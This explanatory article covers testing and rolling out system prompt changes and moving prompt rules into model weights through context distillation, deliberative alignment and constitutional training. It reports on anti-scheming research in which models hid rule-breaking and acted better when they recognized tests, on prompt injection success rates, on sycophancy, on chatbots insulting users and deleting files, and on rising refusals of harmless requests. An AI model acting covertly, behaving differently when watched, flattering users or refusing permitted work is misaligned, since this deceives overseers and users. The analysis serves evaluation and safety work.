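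Repeating each task reduces run-to-run noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, using three models and two agent programs. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose the most likely token each time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, if the same prompt were run twice, the second run would score at least three points lower than the first about 8% of the time by chance.

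Repeating questions has limits, because it doesn't add new kinds of task. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect is 13.2 points when the model answers each question once. Ten answers per question bring that down to 7.5 points, and further repeats would help less and less. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, since this changes the behavior under test. The team should test at the temperature its users get.

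Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller measured this on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was roughly as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The same problem arises when a developer makes 50 test messages by rewording five real complaints.

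Finally, both versions need to run on the same computing setup. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. That is twice the drop the team is trying to detect, so a score from last month on different machines is a poor baseline for today's prompt.

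### Removing lines one at a time

When the new prompt does worse, or has simply grown long, the team can run ablations to find out which lines matter.

Testing many lines produces false alarms. If 20 lines are all harmless, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A team that deletes every line with a "significant" result may therefore delete a useful rule by accident. It could demand stronger evidence, testing each line at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. But this nearly doubles the number of tasks, from about 870 to 1,660 for a three-point effect.

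Retesting only the suspicious lines on fresh tasks often takes less work. A harmless line has a 5% chance of failing one test and a 0.25% chance of failing two. Fresh tasks matter because a quirk in the original ones could produce the same false result again. The same arithmetic applies to slices and separate evaluations, so a team that checks a prompt on 20 slices should expect one to look worse by chance.

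Before the team removes several apparently useless lines together, it should test the prompt without all of them, since lines can interact.

### What a small first release can reveal

Even good tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new prompt to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, stopping if something goes wrong. Another random group keeps the old prompt over the same days, so that a holiday or a change elsewhere in the product affects both groups alike. The developer should assign each user to one version, because otherwise the prompt could change mid-conversation.

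ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so even 1% of them would have been five million people. A test with two groups of that size could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the share of users who finish a task, so a developer's main problem at that scale is choosing what to measure.

Rare harms are harder to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in a million, a developer needs about three million users. Among five million users, it would expect five cases, or about ten if the new prompt doubled the rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A company that starts by releasing the prompt to 1% of its 100,000 users would almost certainly see no cases. These figures assume that someone recognizes each case, which is unlikely if the harm is subtly bad advice.

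A longer trial is better than a larger one for detecting the slow effects of a prompt change. A week's trial can't show whether people come to rely too heavily on a chatbot over several months, or grow tired of its new tone. The developer could keep a small comparison group on the old prompt for months after the general release, although those users would go without any improvement.

Testing a prompt on more users or for longer doesn't help if users like the fault, as they did in OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. Trained readers can instead compare sample replies from both groups against written standards, without knowing which prompt produced each reply. User ratings also leave out people who don't use the product. Someone Grok insulted in a public post on X might never have used the chatbot, and a release to 1% of its users would still have made the insult public.

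### Monitoring and a rehearsed rollback

Before the release starts, the developer should decide what would stop it, such as a specified drop in completed tasks or a single confirmed case of serious harm. Otherwise, people who have worked on the change for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Teams still need to monitor a change after it has passed every check. According to Anthropic, the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in spring 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A team should therefore record which experiments each user is in and avoid running several that affect the same behavior.

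A team should practice rolling back a prompt before it needs to. Codex, for instance, has a built-in copy of its prompts for when the server is unavailable. If a release had already included a bad prompt, restoring the old text on the server would leave the bad version on some users' computers. The team should time how long the old text takes to reach everyone and test the old prompt with the current model.

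A prompt change can be reversed quickly when the previous version is ready. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code 2.1.69 had replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, shrinking the first request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. Claude Code's development history is private, so the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong, or whether Anthropic had only meant to try the change briefly.

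### When to patch first and test afterward

All this can take days, and a fault may be hurting people in the meantime. Let h be the harm the fault does per hour and t the number of hours that testing would take. Let q be the chance that an untested patch causes some new damage that the tests would have caught, and c the size of that damage. If the patch is likely to work, releasing it before testing makes sense when

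h × t > q × c

Nobody can put exact numbers on these, but the comparison separates the clear cases. The value of h is very high when a chatbot encourages suicide, supports a user's delusions, threatens people or reveals private data, or when an agent deletes users' files. It is low for mentions of goblins, wordy answers and too many bullet points, so developers can test patches for these properly before release.

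The developer should first look for a remedy that is already tested. If a prompt edit caused the fault and the model hasn't changed since, restoring the previous prompt is safer than writing a new rule. If an agent is destroying files, the developer can turn off its delete tool. The developer should write new instructions only when neither is possible, or when they can limit the harm while a slower remedy is under way, as with OpenAI's Sunday night edit in April 2025.

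An emergency patch can still get a few checks within an hour. A second person can read it, looking especially for wording that would affect unrelated conversations. The team can then run the old and new prompts on 50 messages that trigger the fault. If the bad behavior appears in 30% of replies with the old prompt and 2% with the new one, the team should see about 15 bad replies and one, respectively. A sample of 50 is enough to show an effect that large. The team should also try a few dozen ordinary requests, which can reveal drastic problems but can't rule out a three-point drop in coding performance.

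The team should start the full test suite as soon as the patch is live and compare the results with those of the earlier prompt. If the patch has caused regressions, the team can narrow the wording or move the rule to a control outside the model. The team should also add the messages that exposed the fault to the regression suite, and record the reason, approval and results as it would for any other change, even if someone has to do this the next morning.

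An emergency patch should also have an expiry date, after which it stays only if someone retests it, renews it and explains why. OpenAI's Sunday night text stayed in ChatGPT's prompt after the faulty model was withdrawn.

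## When a behavior needs training instead

When an emergency rule in the system prompt expires, the developer has to renew it, delete it, or train the model to behave that way without it. To choose, the developer needs to know how much the prompt affects the model's behavior, and can find out by testing the same weights with and without the prompt.

### Claude with and without its product prompt

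Anthropic publishes many comparisons between a model tested through the API with no system prompt and the same model tested with the prompt from claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic (2026) reports one on its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its safety tests. The test used 1,350 pairs of political requests, with the two requests in each pair seeking the same thing from opposite perspectives. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints in 41.4% of cases through the API and 60.2% on claude.ai, where the prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed.

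The prompt made much less difference to whether Sonnet 5.5 answered both requests in a pair with similar depth and quality. It scored 97.9% through the API and 99.0% on claude.ai, compared with 86.2% and 95.7% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5.5 therefore needed almost no prompting to treat the two requests equally. But without a prompt, it acknowledged other viewpoints slightly less often than Sonnet 5, which did so in 45.7% of cases. A new model can make one part of a prompt's rule unnecessary while the other part is still needed.

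Some of the largest gaps are in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In these tests, a Claude model plays a user over several messages, following a description written by Anthropic's policy experts. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 (June 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September), and from the Transparency Hub.

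| Subject | Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| | Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 88% | 96% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 90% | 88% |

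With the prompt, the share of self-harm conversations that Fable 5.1 handled badly fell from 40% to 6%. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 points), but the ranges don't overlap. Later models scored higher on this subject on claude.ai but not through the API, so the product seems to have become safer mainly because the prompt improved or the models responded to it better.

The prompt made no clear difference to the election scores of Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with it. Anthropic noticed in June that its prompt sometimes made Sonnet 5 more permissive toward fictional framings, and something similar may have happened with Sonnet 4.6. The prompt also made models a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on these requests rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

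These comparisons measure the whole prompt, so they don't show which of its lines a developer should train into the model. They also don't describe a typical API product, because most companies write their own prompt. The API score measures the behavior those companies start with, which comes from the weights.

### Signs that a rule belongs in the weights

The strongest reason to train a behavior is that people will use the model without the developer's prompt. A company that builds a counseling service on Fable 5.1, for example, starts from the 60% score unless it writes its own guidance on self-harm. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards, which leaves the work to each customer. An AI company that hosts its own model could instead attach instructions to every API request, as xAI has done, but these may conflict with the customer's instructions.

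When a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer can't ensure that people who run it will keep the system prompt. OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to refuse harmful requests, and warned that developers using them might have to add protections that its hosted products already had. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, but that takes more effort than leaving out a prompt.

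Training also matters when somebody is trying to defeat the rule. Anthropic reported that attackers on a prompt injection benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. Anthropic ran these tests without its extra protections, so most of the improvement probably came from the new weights. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was still 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen, so a developer would also need controls outside the model.

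Prompts can also be useful against persistent users. In the child safety test, the simulated user tried to steer the model toward harm, and Fable 5.1 still went from 84% to 100% with the prompt. But that user couldn't remove the prompt, while an API customer who wants a harmful answer can leave the safety instructions out.

Behaviors that require judgment across many situations are also good candidates for training. A ban on bullet points is easy to write and check. It is harder to write a rule for a conversation in which someone mentions losing a job and, several messages later, asks a question that would be harmless from anyone else. The model has to remember the earlier sign of distress and let it affect the answer. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 noticed such situations about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but acted on them less consistently later. The claude.ai prompt reduced the problem, but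 Anthropic still listed it as something to improve in the model.

The system prompt had less effect on another fault in the same conversations, Sonnet 5's tendency to suggest a diagnosis, usually depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic also added a line to stop Fable 5.1 from describing self-harm as effective, but this only "partially mitigated" the fault. Prompts can improve judgment a great deal, as the overall scores show, but adding another sentence may not fix some of the faults that remain.

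Training a behavior into the model also shortens the prompt. The wellbeing section of Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 has more than 500 words, which the model processes even when the user only wants help with a spreadsheet. But if a rule is harmful, like the length limits that lowered Claude Code's coding score, the developer should fix it first, because training it in would make the damage harder to remove.

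The choice between editing the prompt and training also depends on whether the need will outlast the current model. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to suggest holding ice cubes or similar physical discomfort as a substitute for self-harm, because such techniques can reinforce self-harm. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 made these suggestions more often in June than Sonnet 4.6 had. In September, Mythos 5.1 made them less often than Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept the instruction in the claude.ai prompt. When a fault keeps returning, the developer probably needs to change the training process that produces each new model.

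If a behavior must hold where the system prompt is absent, no wording of the prompt can produce it. Cost is a weaker reason to retrain because it is a matter of degree, and a short rule that works may be worth keeping in the prompt for years.

### What should stay in the prompt

Facts that change usually belong in the prompt. Anthropic uses the system prompt to tell Claude to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because NEDA, another organization, has closed its helpline. The training data probably contains many old pages that recommend the closed line. The instruction lasted through several models and was still in use with Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic can easily edit it if the Alliance's helpline closes too.

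A developer can train facts into a model. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) proposes a way to do this while preserving what the model learned in post-training. But the developer would have to retrain and retest the model after every change, whereas anyone can replace a phone number in a prompt within minutes.

Product details are similar. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, but the model's knowledge ended in June, so it could not have learned about its launch from its training data. The system prompt that Anthropic quotes gives the names of the current models. For prices and message limits, the Opus 4.7 prompt only tells the model to refer users to a support page, so the prompt doesn't need another edit each time a price changes.

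A prompt is also the right way to handle brief emergencies, such as those that justify releasing a patch before testing it fully, and settings that differ by customer. For example, the Opus 4.7 prompt includes an instruction not to curse unless the user asks for it or curses a lot. A crime novelist and a company that teaches children need different settings, and training either setting into the weights would force the other customer to work against it.

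Many behaviors need both methods. For example, a developer can train the model to recognize someone who needs help and offer a suitable service, a skill that stays useful for years. The service's name and contact details can go in the prompt, since they may change at any time.

### Moving a prompt rule into the weights

The most direct way to move a rule into the weights is context distillation, in which a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt the way it does with one. Askell and other Anthropic researchers introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. After they trained the prompt into the weights, the model did about as well as it had with the prompt on many, but not all, of their evaluations.

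The original weights θ, with the system prompt s, serve as the teacher. The student has new weights θ′ and doesn't see the prompt. For many messages x, the developer adjusts θ′ to minimize the average of

KL(p_θ(y | s, x) || p_θ′(y | x)) = Σ p_θ(y | s, x) × ln[p_θ(y | s, x) / p_θ′(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical.

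For a small example, sort replies into those that open with "Certainly" and those that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model opens this way 25% of the time without a prompt and 2% of the time with a rule against it. Before training, the divergence is

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.25) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.75) ≈ 0.21

If training brings the student down to 5%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. At 2%, it is zero, and the student has learned the rule's effect without ever being given the rule.

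A developer can't list every possible reply, so training uses samples. The teacher's probabilities are fixed, so minimizing the divergence means making the teacher's replies more likely under the student. The developer collects a wide range of messages, generates replies with the prompt in place, then removes the prompt and trains on the messages and replies. The developer should also include ordinary messages. The rule barely changes the teacher's replies to these, so they train the student to keep answering such messages as it did before.

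Removing the prompt is essential. *P^2O* (2026) compares this method with training that leaves the extra instructions in place. Training with the instructions improves the model's replies when it has them, but the model may still depend on them after training.

The method also copies the prompt's faults. If the prompt makes the teacher refuse more harmless requests, the student will learn to refuse them too, unless the developer filters those replies out.

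#### Training on the student's own replies

A weakness of the basic method is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, while in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead had the student write the replies, without the prompt. The teacher, which had the prompt, then computed probabilities for each next token in those replies, and training moved the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

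They also reversed the two sides of the divergence. The original version penalizes the student most for rarely writing something the teacher often writes, while the reversed version penalizes it most for writing things the teacher would avoid. In the "Certainly" example, the reversal raises the starting divergence from 0.21 to 0.43, so the reversed version seems well suited to training a ban into the model.

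Ye and colleagues tested this with system prompts that another method had optimized for medical questions. The table gives accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Trained on teacher's replies | Trained on its own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

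The students were more accurate than the prompted models they learned from. A 500-question test has a margin of error of about four points, so some of the differences could be chance, but the order was the same for all three models. The reversed divergence may have helped by concentrating the student on the teacher's most likely answers, which would remove some random errors. The students had also trained on questions from the same dataset, so the table doesn't show how well they would do on other kinds of medical questions.

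These models were much smaller than a frontier chatbot, and the prompts improved their accuracy on tasks much narrower than learning how to talk to someone in distress.

#### Putting the old prompt back

Keeping a rule in the prompt as a precaution after training it into a model can make the model less accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained prompts and hints into small models in 14 setups, covering system prompts, text games and mathematics. In eight of them, giving the trained model its old prompt again lowered its accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

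Their explanation is that training constrains only the replies without the prompt, p_θ′(y | x), and not the replies with it, p_θ′(y | s, x), even though both come from the same weights. They added a penalty for differences between the two, which reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 setups. On average, the share of correct answers that the old prompt overturned fell by 7.2 percentage points.

A developer should therefore test the trained model both with and without the old system prompt rule. If the rule still helps, training hasn't fully replaced it. If the rule now does harm, deleting it from the developer's own products may not be enough, because API customers may have copied it into their own.

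### Training a model to reason about its rules

Context distillation copies the effect of a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to teach models the content of their rules and the reasons for them, so that the models can apply the rules to situations nobody listed.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method from OpenAI. The researchers gave a reasoning model requests, each with the relevant safety policy. For each request, the model wrote reasoning that referred to the policy, then an answer. Another model, which could also see the policy, selected the good examples. The researchers then removed the policy from the input and trained the model on the reasoning and answer together, so it learned to recall the relevant rules and work out how they applied.

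This first stage is close to context distillation, except that the student also learns the teacher's reasoning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a separate model with access to the policy scored the answers. The scoring model did not see the reasoning, because rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach the trained model to hide its real motives.

OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models. It reported that the models became harder to trick into harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. A blunt rule often improves one of these at the expense of the other. OpenAI also reported that the training carried over to kinds of requests it had not covered.

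In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to train models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al.) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models were also more likely to recognize that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

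Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a list of short principles. A model criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies according to a principle from the list, then trained on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of replies, and its judgments of which better fit the principles became the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was less harmful but still explained its objections instead of avoiding difficult questions.

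In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer text, which it announced in *Claude's new constitution*. The new version mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to create training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands the reasons will handle new situations better than one given a list of rules. The same reasoning supports using training for behaviors that need judgment.

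Anthropic has since reported that Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 on a similar measure. These models also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the constitution's effect. Sonnet 5 was also the first Claude model to criticize the constitution for requiring it to obey the firmest rules even when it considers them unethical. A model can criticize a rule and still follow it, but training on a document evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will agree with it.

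### The case against training

Training may not fix the fault. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was working on Mythos 5's problems with self-harm and child safety as it trained future models. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 54% on the long self-harm conversations, and Mythos 5.1, released less than three months later, scored 60%. That difference is well within the margin of error. The child safety score fell from 89% to 84%, also within the margin. Anthropic may not have had time to make the changes it wanted, but in the meantime claude.ai users relied on the system prompt.

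Training can also change behavior beyond its target. OpenAI's reward for a playful style, for example, spread mentions of goblins to other personalities. Attempts to reduce sycophancy have a similar problem. In December 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models would change course when given old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so in 37% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5.

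Sonnet 5 shows a similar trade-off. It was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to be discouraging or dismissive, and Anthropic thought the two changes might be related. A prompt rule can have the same side effect, as the accuracy prompt in *FIGS* did, but a developer can reword the prompt the same day.

Some training methods can limit the side effects on unrelated behavior. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on tips for a navigation game, then measured how well it followed unrelated instructions. Its score fell from 67.3% to 65.4% when it learned from a teacher model's replies, but only to 66.7% when it learned from its own.

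A mistake in training is harder to undo than a bad line in a prompt, because the developer has to retrain the model or return to older weights. If the weights are downloadable, nobody can recall the copies people already have. A trained rule also isn't written in a prompt, where a customer could read it, question it or switch it off.

### Whether better instruction following makes prompts enough

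Some of these results support the opposite view, that developers will need less behavioral training as models get better at following instructions. On the self-harm test, the claude.ai prompt raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 8 points, Sonnet 5's by 27 and Fable 5.1's by 34. Newer models can also keep track of far more instructions than 2025 models could. If a page of guidance can raise a model's score from 60% to 94%, a developer might reasonably choose it over months of training with uncertain results, since anyone can read and correct the text.

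The trend is less clear than it looks, because Anthropic revised the prompt as well as the models, and the later models had more room to improve. The prompt also produced no clear gain on elections. Better prompting can't fix every weakness, even in a model that follows instructions perfectly. Such a model would obey a harmful system prompt unless its training had taught it which instructions to refuse. Prompts also lose some of their effect in long conversations, and people can only write rules for problems they foresee.

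Better instruction following strengthens the case for prompts in products whose developer controls every request. On claude.ai, Anthropic can send its guidance on self-harm with every conversation and revise it whenever experts find a fault. Through the API, it can only recommend similar wording, and users' safety then depends on whether the customer includes it.
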